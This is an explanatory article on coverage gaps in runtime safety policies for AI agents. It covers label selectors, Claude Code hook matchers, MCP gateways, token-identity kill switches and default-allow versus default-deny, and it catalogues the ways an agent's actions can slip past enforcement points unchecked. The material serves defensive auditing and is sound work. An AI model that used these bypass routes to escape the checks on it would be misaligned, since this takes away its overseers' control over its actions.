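# Coverage gaps when safety policies are attached to AI agents by matching rules

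## How a safety policy reaches an agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a web search, a database query or a payment service. A safety policy sets rules for which of those actions are allowed. One rule might let an agent read invoices but not pay them, and another might cap a search at 100 results. An organisation with five agents can attach a policy to each of them by hand. An organisation with several hundred usually writes a matching rule, such as "all agents labelled production", and uses software to find the agents that match. If the matching rule misses an agent, the agent keeps running unchecked, usually without an error message. Security engineers would call this a coverage gap, and it can arise at several places between the model and the outside world.

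### From the model's request to its effect

A language model only produces text. That text can include a tool call, which is a request to run a named function or service with given arguments. The software around the model, called the harness, reads the text, runs any tool call and passes the result back to the model. A harness can also start other agents, called subagents, to do part of a task.

Many tools live on separate servers, which agents reach through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the application that contains the model acts as the host and opens one client connection per server. A server may be a process on the same machine or a remote service, and the host is responsible for enforcing security policies and consent. The specification of 28 July 2026 describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model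 can find and call them by itself. Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to deny a call. Nobody can monitor every call from several hundred agents, so operators delegate much of that veto to software.

The software has two parts. The enforcement point, which some papers call an "interception point", is where the system intercepts an action and applies a policy to it. The decision point is the service that the enforcement point queries for a ruling. In Oathpost, one such system described in Shaw's *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026), the enforcement point sends the caller's role and identity, the tool, the arguments and the target. The decision point then evaluates every rule and returns ALLOW or DENY.

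Shaw's example is a research assistant that is allowed to search company filings with a tool called `sec_search`, but only for up to 100 results. Suppose the model calls the tool for 500.

1. The model writes a request for `sec_search`, with some search text and a limit of 500.
2. The harness reads the request. A wrapper around the tool function, or a hook that the harness runs before each tool call, can consult the decision point here.
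3. The harness sends the call to the MCP server. A gateway, a relay standing in front of the server, can refuse to forward it. Since the July 2026 release, Model Context Protocol (2026) requires each HTTP request to carry the method and the tool name in its headers, so a gateway can authorise a call without opening the message. The limit of 500 sits in the message body, though, and a gateway that reads only headers cannot enforce the cap.
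4. The tool runs. If it runs on the agent's side, a proxy on the outgoing network path can check the destination of any web request it makes.
5. The operating-system kernel carries out the reads, writes and connections. *AgentBouncer* (2026) puts its check at this level: it intercepts each system call and evaluates it before the kernel executes it, so a denied operation never takes effect.

The information available to a check depends on which of these places it occupies. The table draws on Shaw for the four higher placements, and its last row follows Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026), whose *guardscope* is a framework for measuring which actions a control actually checks.

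| Where the check sits | What it sees | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper in the agent's own code | Every argument and the tool's definition | The network target |
| Gateway in front of an MCP server | Tool name and arguments | The client's identity, except from the gateway's own configuration |
| Proxy on the network path | Destination, and the top-level fields of a JSON body | The tool's definition |
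| Hook in a coding agent | Tool name and input, as the coding agent reports them | Side effects of a shell command once the hook has allowed it |
| Kernel | File paths, network endpoints, process history | Tool and session identity |

A control can evaluate only the actions that pass through it. A harness can start a tool server as a local child process, and agent code can open a network connection directly, both of which bypass a gateway. Toyoda and colleagues list 15 action paths in all. *Kairos* (2026) describes the same limit for checks at the layer where a harness dispatches tool calls, which cover only the actions an agent declares. A check in the kernel covers more actions but has less information about each one. It can't apply a policy for "all tools whose name starts with ledger" to file and socket operations unless another component supplies the tool's name.

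### Three ways to attach a policy

Some of the most careful terms for linking policies to the things they govern come from outside AI. Kubernetes is a widely used system for running software across many machines, and Gateway API is its standard for routing network traffic. Gateway API's design memorandum *GEP-713* describes how one object can carry rules for another, a pattern it calls policy attachment.

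The simplest way to attach a policy is to list in it the names of the objects it governs. If a listed object does not exist, the policy's status should read "TargetNotFound", so a misspelt name is visible. But according to the memorandum, policies limited to a single target lead to duplicate copies, which are harder to maintain and more likely to become inconsistent. A new agent also has no policy until somebody remembers to add its name to one.

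Attachment by inheritance puts a policy on a parent object and applies it to everything beneath that object. In Gateway API, a policy on a gateway can extend to every route attached to that gateway, including routes created later. For agents, the parent might be a project, an account or a shared gateway. An object can have two parents, which creates a gap that is easy to overlook. If a route is attached to two gateways and only one carries the policy, the policy covers only the traffic that arrives through that gateway. The same would be true of a tool server that agents can reach through two gateways.

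A selector sets a policy's scope with a condition instead of a list. The condition tests labels (key-value pairs such as `env=prod`) or tool names, and the policy applies wherever the condition is true. Operators who run many agents prefer selectors because one line can govern a thousand agents, a new agent is covered once it has the right label, and the security team doesn't need to know every agent's name or owner. The drawback is that whoever writes the labels decides, perhaps without knowing it, which agents the policy governs.

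A company requires human approval for payments and attaches that policy to every agent with the label `env=prod`. Its invoice agent has that label, but another team set up its refund agent with the label `env=production`. The policy therefore doesn't attach to the refund agent, which makes payments without approval.

The selector `env=prod` does not match an agent labeled `env=production`, so a policy that uses it does not reach that agent. The label and the selector are both valid, and the selector has evaluated correctly even if its author expected it to match two agents and it matched one. The software reports no error like "TargetNotFound" because it has no list of expected targets to compare the matches against.

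The owner of the refund agent may be no better placed to notice. Gateway API illustrates what it calls the discoverability problem with a story about a developer whose service is retrying requests for no reason she can find. The cause is a retry policy on the whole namespace, and she doesn't have permission to view policies of that kind. Someone who cannot see which policies apply to an agent also cannot tell when none apply.

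### A definition of coverage

An auditor needs something to count. Take a policy $P$ that an organisation requires, an agent $a$, and a tool path $t$, meaning a route by which the agent's action reaches its effect, whether or not the action is a declared tool call. The pair is covered when three conditions hold together:

$$\text{covered}_P(a,t) \iff S_P(a,t) \,\wedge\, E_P(a,t) \,\wedge\, F_P(a,t)$$

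- $S_P(a,t)$: the policy's selector returns true for this agent and path.
- $E_P(a,t)$: an enforcement point that applies $P$ lies on the path.
- $F_P(a,t)$: the policy is in force, so no other policy overrides it, it is not in record-only mode, and the check has not failed.

Let $U$ be the set of usable pairs: every agent for which the organisation requires the policy, combined with every path that agent can use. Then

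$$\text{coverage}(P) = \frac{|\{(a,t) \in U : \text{covered}_P(a,t)\}|}{|U|}$$

and every usable pair outside the numerator is a coverage gap.

Suppose the invoice agent and the refund agent can each reach the payment service by two routes, through a tool server behind a gateway and through a shell command. The approval policy selects only the invoice agent and is enforced only at the gateway, so it covers one of the four agent-route pairs, or 25%. Correcting the refund agent's label raises coverage to 50%, but both shell routes remain uncovered. If somebody then leaves the policy in record-only mode after a trial, coverage drops to zero, even with correct labels and a working gateway.

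If an auditor builds $U$, the set in the denominator, from the policy's own list of matches, the selector condition will always hold, because any agent the selector missed will also be missing from $U$. The ratio also gives a payment path the same weight as a weather lookup, so it can be high even when a payment path is uncovered.

Removing a pair from $U$ legitimately closes a gap, because a path that cannot be used needs no policy. Toyoda and colleagues distinguish actions that a control checks from actions prevented by a mechanism outside the policy, such as a network filter that blocks all direct outgoing connections.

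Any of the three conditions can fail while the other two hold. The refund agent's label makes selection fail even though the gateway works and the policy is switched on. If the harness starts a tool server as a local process, the path condition fails even for an agent with correct labels. Failures of the third condition are probably the hardest to notice, because the policy exists, matches the right agents and is in the right place.

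Under GEP-713, a policy can have the status "Accepted" and still have no effect because another policy has fully overridden it. A second status field records the override, so a dashboard that shows only the first would not reveal the problem. A policy can also have no effect on an agent's actions in record-only mode. In Oathpost's version, called "observe" mode, the decision point evaluates the policy and records its decision, but the action proceeds regardless. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes mediation, which is being present and evaluating, from enforcement, which is blocking, changing or undoing the action. A log full of denials proves only mediation, because the denied actions may still have gone ahead.

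The check itself can also fail. Shaw sent 1,360 generated test cases through Oathpost's four enforcement points, which share one decision point. In five cases, each with an integer of $2^{53}$ or more among the arguments, the coding-agent hook could not process the number and never queried the decision point. Fail-closed sessions refused the call without writing a decision record, while fail-open sessions did not stop the call and only incremented a counter of missing evidence. Oathpost's default is fail-open with an alert, so setting a policy to "enforce" does not make it fail-closed.

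This was a development version of a single system, tested by its own author on synthetic requests, so it doesn't show how often such faults occur in production. It does show a weakness in counting pairs. The hook applied to nearly every call on its path but missed a few unusual ones. The third condition has to hold for every call the path can carry, so a single successful test call is weak evidence that a pair is covered.

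### Complete mediation

The requirement that a check never be skipped is more than fifty years old. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, addressed shared US Air Force computers on which a malicious user might hold a legitimate account. The study proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs with a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson required any implementation to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely.

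Anderson concluded from the "always invoked" requirement that if operators suspend the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. The study applied this to the operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended. The whole operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify. An agent that a selector misses is like those exempt programs. The organisation is relying on the agent itself to behave, and nobody can analyse a large language model to the standard Anderson set for the checker.

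Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* gave the principle its usual name, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They extended it beyond normal operation to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They also called for a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and a label that any team can type does not meet that standard.

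Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles explains why selector gaps go unnoticed. They advised designers to start from no access and grant permissions, rather than start from access and list exclusions. A mistake in the permissions tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in the exclusions tends to allow something and may go unnoticed in normal use. A selector that attaches restrictions to otherwise unrestricted agents is a system of exclusions. Under default-deny, where the system refuses whatever no rule explicitly allows, the refund agent's label would have stopped all refunds, and its owner would have complained within hours.

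Recent designs for agents use a reference monitor but handle its "always invoked" requirement in different ways. *Kairos* tries to build it in by isolating the agent so that its only channel is the one the monitor watches. *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorising tool calls with a formally verified core, assumes the requirement is met. Its guarantees hold if all relevant sends, writes and delegations pass through a point that the model includes. This assumption is reasonable for proving a theorem, but the operator still has to establish that it is true of the agents actually running.

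### Coverage gaps and wrong decisions

Full coverage would not make agents safe, because a policy can apply and still produce the wrong decision. If someone types a limit of 1,000 where the organisation meant 100, the request for 500 filings reaches the decision point, receives an ALLOW and goes through. Toyoda and colleagues state that "checked" means only that an action's channel crossed an enforcement point, not that the control decided correctly. The information a policy relies on can also be wrong. *Agenra* describes a compromised directory that returns the wrong address while the monitor correctly follows its lookup rule.

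Shaw describes a borderline fault in which the enforcement point drops an argument or rewrites a host name before the request reaches the decision point, which then rules on a different action from the one the agent attempted. By the definition above, the pair is covered because the policy selected the call, was on its path and was in force, so the result is a wrong decision. Shaw's tests did show a coverage gap when the hook never queried the decision point and the session let the call through.

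A wrong decision normally leaves a record, so someone reading the decision log can find the bad ALLOW and correct the rule behind it. An agent that no selector matched, or a path with no enforcement point, leaves no entry there. To find those gaps, an auditor has to start from an independent inventory of agents and the paths open to them.

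## How matching rules select agents and tool calls

To cover an agent or tool call, a policy must first select it, which depends on how the software compares the policy's selector with a label or name. The comparison rules differ between products and, in at least one product, between two settings that accept the same text. Kubernetes has a well-documented language for selecting objects by label, and operators of some agent gateways write their policies as Kubernetes objects.

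### Label selectors in Kubernetes

A Kubernetes object, such as a running program, can have many labels but only one value per key. The March 2026 version of Kubernetes' *Labels and Selectors* says that users can invent their own conventions and can add or change labels at any time. Its examples use the key `environment` with the values `dev`, `qa` and `production`, but a team is free to write `env=prod` instead.

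A selector is a list of requirements on those labels:

- An equality test compares one value, as in `env=prod` or `env!=prod`.
- A set test compares several, as in `env in (prod, production)` or `env notin (dev, qa)`.
- An existence test ignores the value. `env` is true of any object that has the key, and `!env` is true of any object that lacks it.

A comma between requirements means "and". There is no "or" operator, although `in` allows a choice of values for one key. The selector `env=prod,env=production`, written to catch both spellings of production, is valid but can never match, because no object can have two values for `env`.

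The result for an object that lacks the key is easy to get wrong. Write $\text{keys}(L)$ for the keys among an object's labels $L$, and $L(k)$ for the value of key $k$. The two equality tests are then

$$\text{equal}(k,v) \iff k \in \text{keys}(L) \wedge L(k) = v$$

$$\text{notequal}(k,v) \iff k \notin \text{keys}(L) \vee L(k) \neq v$$

The `!=` test is the exact negation of `=`. An object without the key fails `=`, so it passes `!=`, and `notin` works the same way. The selector `env!=dev` therefore selects agents labelled `prod` and also every agent with no `env` label. To select only agents that have an environment other than `dev`, the policy author has to add the existence test and write `env,env!=dev`.

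| Selector | `env=prod` | `env=production` | `env=dev` | no `env` label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `env=prod` | match | – | – | – |
| `env in (prod, production)` | match | match | – | – |
| `env!=dev` | match | match | – | match |
| `env,env!=dev` | match | match | – | – |
| `!env` | – | – | – | match |
| empty selector | match | match | match | match |
| null selector | – | – | – | – |

A negative test is usually safer in a policy that restricts agents. A rule that requires approval for payments wherever `env!=dev` covers the refund agent, which is labelled `env=production`, and any agent with no labels. But a negative test is dangerous in a policy that relaxes a check. A rule that exempts every agent with `env!=prod` from approval would exempt the refund agent, because `production` is not `prod`, along with any unlabelled production agent.

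Two policies can also cover the whole fleet if one uses the negation of the other's selector, because every agent matches exactly one of `env=prod` and `env!=prod`. Two policies that select `env=prod` and `env=dev` miss any agent that has a different `env` value or no `env` label.

The last two rows of the table look alike in a configuration file but have opposite effects. Kubernetes' *LabelSelector*, the reference page for the data type, defines an empty selector as matching all objects and a null selector as matching none. An empty selector matches everything because an object must satisfy every requirement, and there are none to fail. A null selector was never supplied, so there is no test to apply. Deleting the last requirement from a selector therefore extends the policy to every object, while deleting the selector itself may switch the policy off.

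"May" is needed there because the meaning of an empty or unspecified selector in Kubernetes depends on the context, and the designers of each object type should document it. *GEP-724* describes an early version of Gateway API in which a gateway could have a label selector for the routes it would serve. The selector was optional, and by default a gateway took every route in its own namespace, so leaving the selector out meant "no restriction" and not "no match". An auditor who finds no selector has to look up what that means for that type of object.

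### How a label selector misses an agent

The simplest coverage gap is an agent with no label. A list filtered by the policy's own selector leaves such agents out, so an auditor has to list all objects and show the label as a column to find them. In an example listing from Kubernetes, two web-server pods (a pod is the unit in which Kubernetes runs programs) have `<none>` under "tier" and "role". The selector `tier=frontend` would skip them, just as it skips a database.

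A misspelt value is harder to spot than a missing one because the column is filled in. A list of the distinct values used for each key, with counts, shows most misspellings at once. Adding the known variants to an `in` test fixes the policy only for those variants.

A selector matches agents created after the rule as long as the system keeps evaluating the selector, but an agent can start running before it is labeled. If a policy selects agents labeled `env=prod`, and an agent starts at 9:00 but its owner adds that label at 9:20, the policy does not select the agent for the first twenty minutes. An inspection at 10:00 shows nothing wrong.

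Bulk repairs have a similar weakness. The Kubernetes documentation describes a command that finds every pod with a given label and adds another label to it. The command changes only the pods that exist when it runs. Pods created later take their labels from their definitions, so unless somebody also corrects those definitions, the gap returns as new pods replace old ones.

A selector can also match nothing. Unlike a missing named target, an empty result may be intentional, for instance when the security team writes the policy before the first agent exists, so there is no good reason for the software to reject it.

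A count is more useful than an error here. The GEP-724 redesign added a field to each gateway listener showing how many routes had successfully attached. A zero in such a field should prompt a question, but a reader won't notice a one that should be a two without already knowing how many to expect. Nobody had written down the expected number for the invoice and refund agents.

### Selecting by identity in a token

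Another weakness of labels is that anyone who can edit an agent's definition can usually set them. A gateway can instead match on an identity from a signed token, which an agent cannot easily alter. This removes one source of error but introduces another, as in a product from the integration company MuleSoft.

MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* (documentation current in December 2026) describes two policies for its self-managed Omni Gateways. Operators attach both to a model proxy, through which agents reach a language model. The Rogue Agent Detection policy monitors traffic and flags risky behaviour. A person reviews the flag and can quarantine the agent. The Agent Kill Switch policy blocks quarantined agents at the proxy.

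Each policy has an Agent Identity Selector field containing an expression, such as `claims.act.sub`, that extracts an identifier from the agent's token. This selector produces a value, whereas `env=prod` tests a condition. The kill switch compares the extracted identifier with those it should block. MuleSoft requires the same expression in both policies.

Suppose an operator enters `claims.act.sub` in the detection policy and, by mistake, `claims.email` in the kill switch. The detection policy flags `refund-agent-3`, and a reviewer quarantines it. On the agent's next request, the kill switch reads an email address from the token and compares it with `refund-agent-3`. The comparison requires an exact match, so it fails and the agent keeps its access. The detection policy is working and both expressions are valid, so an auditor has to compare the two fields to find the mistake.

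The detection and kill switch policies each apply to one proxy at a time, and both depend on a third policy, JWT Validation, which verifies the token and publishes its contents. An agent that can reach three proxies needs nine attachments, three per proxy, and quarantine blocks it only at proxies that have the kill switch. Even where the detection policy is attached, it forwards every request if it has no detection rules, and a "Custom" rule has no effect until somebody writes a prompt for it.

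### Claude Code's matchers

Rules usually select a tool call by matching the tool's name. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users register hooks, which are commands or other checks that the harness runs at fixed points in a session. `PreToolUse` hooks run just before a tool call and can block it. A field called the matcher specifies which calls trigger the hook.

As of December 2026, Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists three ways Claude Code can interpret a matcher, depending on which characters the matcher contains.

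| What the matcher contains | How Claude Code reads it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only `*` | Every tool matches | `*` |
| Only letters, digits, underscores, hyphens, spaces, commas and vertical bars | One exact name, or a list of exact names | `Edit, Write` |
| Any other character | A regular expression that may match anywhere in the name | `^Notebook` |

A regular expression is a pattern in which `.` stands for any character and `*` means "zero or more of the preceding item". The expression is unanchored, so it can match any part of a name. `Edit` matches only the tool called Edit, but `Edit.*` also matches NotebookEdit. A regular expression that should match only a whole name needs `^` at the start and `$` at the end, as in `^Edit$`.

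One added character can therefore change whether Claude Code reads a matcher as an exact name or a regular expression, and this causes the most striking of the documented misses. Tools on MCP servers have names like `mcp__<server>__<tool>`, such as `mcp__memory__create_entities`. Someone who wants to check every tool on the "memory" server might reasonably write `mcp__memory`. That string contains only letters and underscores, so Claude Code compares it as an exact name. No tool is called `mcp__memory`, so the hook never runs. The working form is `mcp__memory__.*`, where the full stop and asterisk make the matcher a regular expression.

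Matchers can also miss tools that come from plugins. A plugin is a package of extensions for Claude Code, and it can include its own MCP server. The harness adds the plugin's name to the names of that server's tools. If a plugin called `my-plugin` includes a server called `db`, its query tool becomes `mcp__plugin_my-plugin_db__query`, which a matcher written for `mcp__db__.*` doesn't catch. So when a team moves a server into a plugin to make it easier to distribute, the team's existing hooks for that server stop matching, even if the server's code hasn't changed.

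The rule "all tools whose name starts with ledger" shows how these details combine. Take a bookkeeping server called `books` with a tool `ledger_post`, a copy of it inside a plugin called `acme`, and an unrelated search tool on a wiki server. Applying Anthropic's rules to six plausible matchers gives these results:

| Matcher | `mcp__books__ledger_post` | `mcp__plugin_acme_books__ledger_post` | `mcp__wiki__knowledge_search` |
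|---|---|---|---|
| `ledger` | – | – | – |
| `^ledger` | – | – | – |
| `mcp__books` | – | – | – |
| `mcp__books__.*` | match | – | – |
| `ledger*` | match | match | match |
| `mcp__.*__ledger.*` | match | match | – |

The first matcher is an exact name that no tool has. The second fails because the full tool names start with `mcp__`, not `ledger`. The fifth looks like a file-name wildcard, but as a regular expression it means "ledge" followed by any number of r's, so it also matches names containing "knowledge". Only the last works as intended. Three of the six match nothing, though each looks sensible to a reader who doesn't know which characters determine whether a matcher is read as an exact name or a regular expression.

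Claude Code has a second mechanism, permission rules, which allow a tool, deny it or make the harness ask the user first. These rules also name tools but follow different conventions from hook matchers. According to a May 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, the rule `mcp__puppeteer` covers every tool on the "puppeteer" server. The same form in a hook matcher covers none of them. By late October 2026, according to Anthropic, a wildcard pattern in a deny rule had to match the full tool name, so `B*` there means names that begin with B. In a hook matcher, `B*` means "zero or more B's", which every name satisfies. An engineer who copies a working deny rule into a hook can end up with a hook that never runs or one that runs for every tool.

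A software update can also change which calls a matcher selects. From version 2.1.314, a `PreToolUse` hook with the matcher `Bash`, the name of the shell tool, also runs for shell commands that the agent starts through a separate tool called Monitor. Earlier versions do not run the hook for those commands, so agents with identical settings have different coverage if some of them run an earlier version.

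### Mistakes that raise an error and mistakes that don't

Some hook events don't support matchers, including `Stop`, which fires when the model finishes responding, and `UserPromptSubmit`, which fires when a user sends a prompt. Anthropic says Claude Code silently ignores any matcher added to one of these events, so the hook runs every time the event occurs. For a safety check, running too often is a better error than running too rarely.

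A second filter, the `if` field, tests a tool's name and arguments together, so it works only on tool events such as `PreToolUse`. On any other event, a hook with an `if` field never runs. The same misunderstanding about the first filter produces a check that always fires, even though the two fields have similar purposes and sit close together in the same file. Capitalisation also matters. Anthropic notes in a troubleshooting list for its software development kit, which uses the same matcher rules, that the event name must be `PreToolUse`, not `preToolUse`.

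When Claude Code cannot work out which commands a line of shell script will run, it runs the hook regardless of the pattern in the `if` field. Anthropic still calls the filter best-effort and recommends permission rules for a firm allow or deny.

Anthropic describes a check for typing errors in permission rules, which warns at startup when a deny or ask rule names no known tool. The check skips any name that contains an underscore or an asterisk, and so skips every MCP tool, because their names all begin with `mcp__`. The reason is probably that a server may connect after startup, and its tools would look unknown until then. A misspelt rule for an MCP payment server therefore produces no warning, although a misspelt rule for a built-in tool does.

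Some targeting mistakes can be caught before a policy takes effect. The gateway agentgateway, which runs on Kubernetes and carries traffic between agents, models and tools, divides each policy into sections. Its documentation page *Targeting and merging* lists the kinds of object each section can target. For example, the `frontend` section accepts only a gateway, and the setting for MCP traffic cannot target an ordinary Kubernetes service. If an author points a section at the wrong kind of object, the Kubernetes API server rejects the whole policy with a validation error.

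This is as if Claude Code failed to load a configuration with a matcher on `Stop`, so whoever wrote it learns of the mistake while still looking at the file. But the check covers only the kind of object a rule targets, and agentgateway also accepts target selectors. Validation can catch a rule that could never apply, but not a selector such as `env=prod` that matches too few agents.

### Names and effects

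Even a correct matcher selects only a name, and the harm or benefit comes from whatever that name refers to. In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) traces many coding agent failures to a check that approves a name that a later step resolves to a different object.

File editing is the standard example. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* shows a hook with the matcher `Edit|Write` that refuses changes to sensitive files, then points out that the agent can also change those files through shell commands. The matcher selects two tools by name, but the organisation wanted to select any tool call that changes a sensitive file.

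Anthropic's guide offers three hooks as remedies, all of which detect a change after it has happened. A `Stop` hook can scan the whole working directory once per turn. A hook that also matches the shell tools can list the changed files after each call, and a `FileChanged` hook runs when a particular file changes on disk, whichever program wrote it. To prevent the change, the guide recommends a sandbox, which limits the files that commands can write.

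Rules about shell commands have the same limit. A permission rule such as `Bash(git push *)` matches the text of a command, so it can miss a command that is written differently but runs the same program with the same effect. Anthropic says a deny rule of this kind covers the form the agent usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". An auditor should record such a rule as a guard against ordinary mistakes and look elsewhere for enforcement.

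The same MCP tool can have different names in different configurations, because the server part of the name is whatever the user called the server. If one developer registers the payment service as `payments` and another as `pay`, a matcher for `mcp__payments__.*` covers the first developer's agent and misses the second's, although both reach the same service. This is the same problem as with the labels `prod` and `production`, but few people think of a server name as a label. Some tools also have a display name that differs from the real one. The transcript shows "Stop Task" for the tool named `TaskStop`, for example, and neither hooks nor permission rules match the display name. A rule that uses a name copied from the screen therefore won't match such a tool, and Anthropic mentions a startup warning only for deny and ask rules.

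Rules that test a call's arguments, like label selectors, have to treat a missing key as either a match or a non-match. In Claude Code, a deny or ask rule can test an argument, so `Agent(model:opus)` matches a call that starts a subagent with the model "opus". The rule compares the literal text of the call, so it doesn't match a call that uses the model's full identifier. `Agent(model:*)` doesn't match a call that leaves the model out, even though the asterisk stands for any value and the call still runs on some model. Kubernetes' `notin`, by contrast, counts a missing key as a match.

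Rules still match on names because names are available before the action happens and take almost no computation to compare, and because a person can read the rule and understand its intent. However, a list of matched names does not show what each tool can do, so an auditor has to establish that separately.

### The discoverability problem

An agent's owner may be unable to see the policies that govern the agent. Gateway API's designers described this discoverability problem. Inheritance makes it worse, because a policy may name a gateway or a namespace but change things one or two levels below it.

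The second half of their story about the developer with unexplained retries matters more for coverage. Because she doesn't want retries, her colleague in operations deletes the namespace's retry policy. Within moments, alerts arrive for every service in the namespace. All of them had been failing often, and the retries had hidden the failures. When the developer asks what else applies to her services, she learns that there are about 47 policies for her part of the system and a couple of hundred overall, and that the team's tooling can relate policies to workloads in only one direction.

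She needed to know which policies affected her service, and the colleague needed to know how many services the policy affected before removing it. Gateway API's designers want the system to show an object's owner up to three things, in rising order of usefulness: that some policy affects the object, which policy it is, and which settings it applies. An administrator needs to see everything a given policy affects. For safety policies, this view also shows how many agents would lose a check if the policy were deleted or its selector narrowed.

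Gateway API proposes that the software responsible for a policy write a marker on each object the policy affects. For a hypothetical ColorPolicy, the marker would be a status condition whose name ends in `ColorPolicyAffected`. An auditor could then list the agents that lack the marker for a required policy. The convention is experimental and only recommended, so a missing marker can mean either that the policy doesn't apply to the agent or that the implementation doesn't write markers.

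Markers are also hard to keep up to date, because one change to a policy may require an update to every object it governs. The designers call this the fanout problem, and a burst of such updates can overload the central server that stores the objects. When a selector governs a thousand agents, each agent's owner has good reason to want a marker, but one policy change may then require a thousand updates. The designers instead suggest command-line tools that compute on request which policies apply to an object. One such tool, gwctl, can already display an object's effective policies.

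### The dispute over label selectors in Gateway API

Gateway API's designers have twice argued about whether label selectors belong in their system, and both times they decided against them, for different reasons.

The first argument concerned how gateways selected routes. In the early version, the owner of a gateway wrote a label selector, and the gateway served the routes that matched. Route owners chose their own labels and could match the selector whenever they liked, so GEP-724 calls the gateway owner's apparent control "nothing but security theater". The designers also complained that the namespace filter used a separate selector, so a user had to run two label lookups and find the routes that appeared in both to learn which ones a gateway served. They also objected to the permissive default, which made it easy to expose an application by accident.

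The designers replaced the selector with a handshake in which each route names the gateway it should join and each gateway specifies which namespaces it trusts. According to the proposal, this may make it harder to see which routes are attached to a given gateway, and anyone who adds or replaces a gateway has to edit the routes. The designers also considered keeping the selector and adding a separate grant of trust. They called this alternative compelling but rejected it, partly because it would not have prevented accidental exposure.

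In the proposal's example, the gateway still selects its trusted namespace by a label, `kubernetes.io/metadata.name`, whose prefix Kubernetes reserves for its own core components. The selector that the designers removed relied on labels that belonged to the people it was meant to control.

The second argument was about whether a policy should be able to choose its targets by label. Gateway API's *GEP-2649* said that selectors, or a list of several targets, "would enable compelling functionality". But they would also complicate an already complex system and probably cause more conflicts between policies, since two selectors can overlap without either policy's author noticing. It settled on one named target per policy, which could be a large one such as a whole namespace.

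That position has since softened. The project now lists GEP-2649 as "Declined", and the later memorandum, GEP-713, requires a list of targets and permits references "by name or using other referencing mechanisms". At least one product, Agentgateway, supports target selectors.

The case for selectors is strongest for a large and changing fleet. The objection about conflicts matters less for safety restrictions than for network settings. Two overlapping restrictions may annoy an agent's owner, but the organisation was trying to avoid having an agent that no restriction selects.

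The "security theater" objection is harder to answer. In GEP-724, a route owner could add a label to gain something. With a safety policy, an agent's owner can escape the policy by omitting or mistyping a label, even by accident. The handshake that worked for routes would not help here, because it would depend on each agent's owner opting in to being restricted. The surviving namespace selector is a better model. If the platform that starts an agent writes the label, and the agent's owner cannot change it, then `env=prod` records where the agent runs. If owners write their own labels, the same selector covers only the agents whose owners labeled them correctly.

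## What happens when several policies match, or none

A selector can leave an agent with no policy, or with several that conflict. The outcome then depends on the system's default for requests that no policy matches and its method for combining overlapping policies, both of which policy authors seldom think about.

### When no policy matches

Some systems allow anything that no policy selects. In Kubernetes, a pod accepts network connections from anywhere until a NetworkPolicy for incoming traffic selects it. The gateway agentgateway likewise allows all requests when it has no rules, according to the evaluation order in its *HTTP authorization*.

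Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon's cloud business AWS, has the opposite default. An AWS service called Policy in AgentCore uses Cedar to authorise tool calls that agents send through an AgentCore gateway. According to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* (current in December 2026), the service allows a request only if a policy permits it, and a matching `forbid` rule overrides any permits.

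The refund agent is labelled `env=production`, so rules written for `env=prod` don't match it. In a default-allow system with the rule "agents with `env=prod` need approval for payments", the agent pays refunds without approval. In a default-deny system with the rule "agents with `env=prod` may make approved payments", the gateway refuses all the agent's refunds. People notice the second failure sooner because, as Saltzer and Schroeder explained, it blocks something legitimate.

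*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a study of approval and stop controls in agent software, draws the same contrast for tools that a developer forgot to connect to a check. If such a tool can still reach the network, it acts silently. If the operating system blocks its access, its first external action fails with an error. How soon anyone notices still depends on how often the agent acts. If an agent issues refunds once a quarter, a wrong label can go unnoticed for three months under either default.

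Default-deny blocks a request only when no permit matches it. Suppose the security team permits every agent to call the payment tool, then forbids unapproved payments by agents with `env=prod`. The refund agent lacks that label, so the `forbid` rule doesn't match it, but the broad permit does, and the payment goes through. The restriction still depends on a label, even though the system denies by default. An auditor should find each `forbid` rule that tests a label and work out what the permits would allow if that rule didn't match.

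AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* (May 2026) explains that once an operator associates a policy with a gateway, the gateway by default blocks all tool traffic routed through it. Operators choose which gateways get a policy engine, the component that evaluates the rules, so this default doesn't apply to gateways without one.

In agentgateway, the default depends on whether any allow rule exists. If an operator has written only deny and require rules, the gateway allows every request those rules don't block. Adding one allow rule makes the gateway refuse every request that no allow rule matches. Deleting the last allow rule therefore makes the gateway allow everything the remaining rules don't block.

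The kind of rule also determines what happens to an agent whose token lacks the expected claim (a named value in the token). The table applies agentgateway's rules to three agents with valid tokens, assuming each row's rule is the only one in force.

| Rule | `group` is `eng` | `group` is `sales` | No `group` claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny if `jwt.group != 'eng'` | allowed | denied | allowed |
| Require `jwt.group == 'eng'` | allowed | denied | denied |
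| Allow if `jwt.group == 'eng'` | allowed | denied | denied |

The deny rule misses the agent with no claim because agentgateway treats an expression it cannot evaluate as false. agentgateway's *Authorization* calls deny rules error-prone for this reason and recommends require rules instead. In Kubernetes, by contrast, the label selector `env!=dev` does select an object with no `env` label. An engineer who moves a `!=` rule between the two systems therefore changes how it treats unlabelled agents.

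### The operators' case against default-deny

Operators who resist default-deny mostly fear outages, and the product documentation supports that concern. If an author writes agentgateway rules that test token claims but forgets to configure token validation, no expression can match. The gateway then denies all traffic, which can stop every agent behind it, even though the policy's status is still accepted and attached. A require rule on the caller's network address has the same effect if a load balancer is in front of the gateway, because the gateway receives the balancer's address instead of the caller's.

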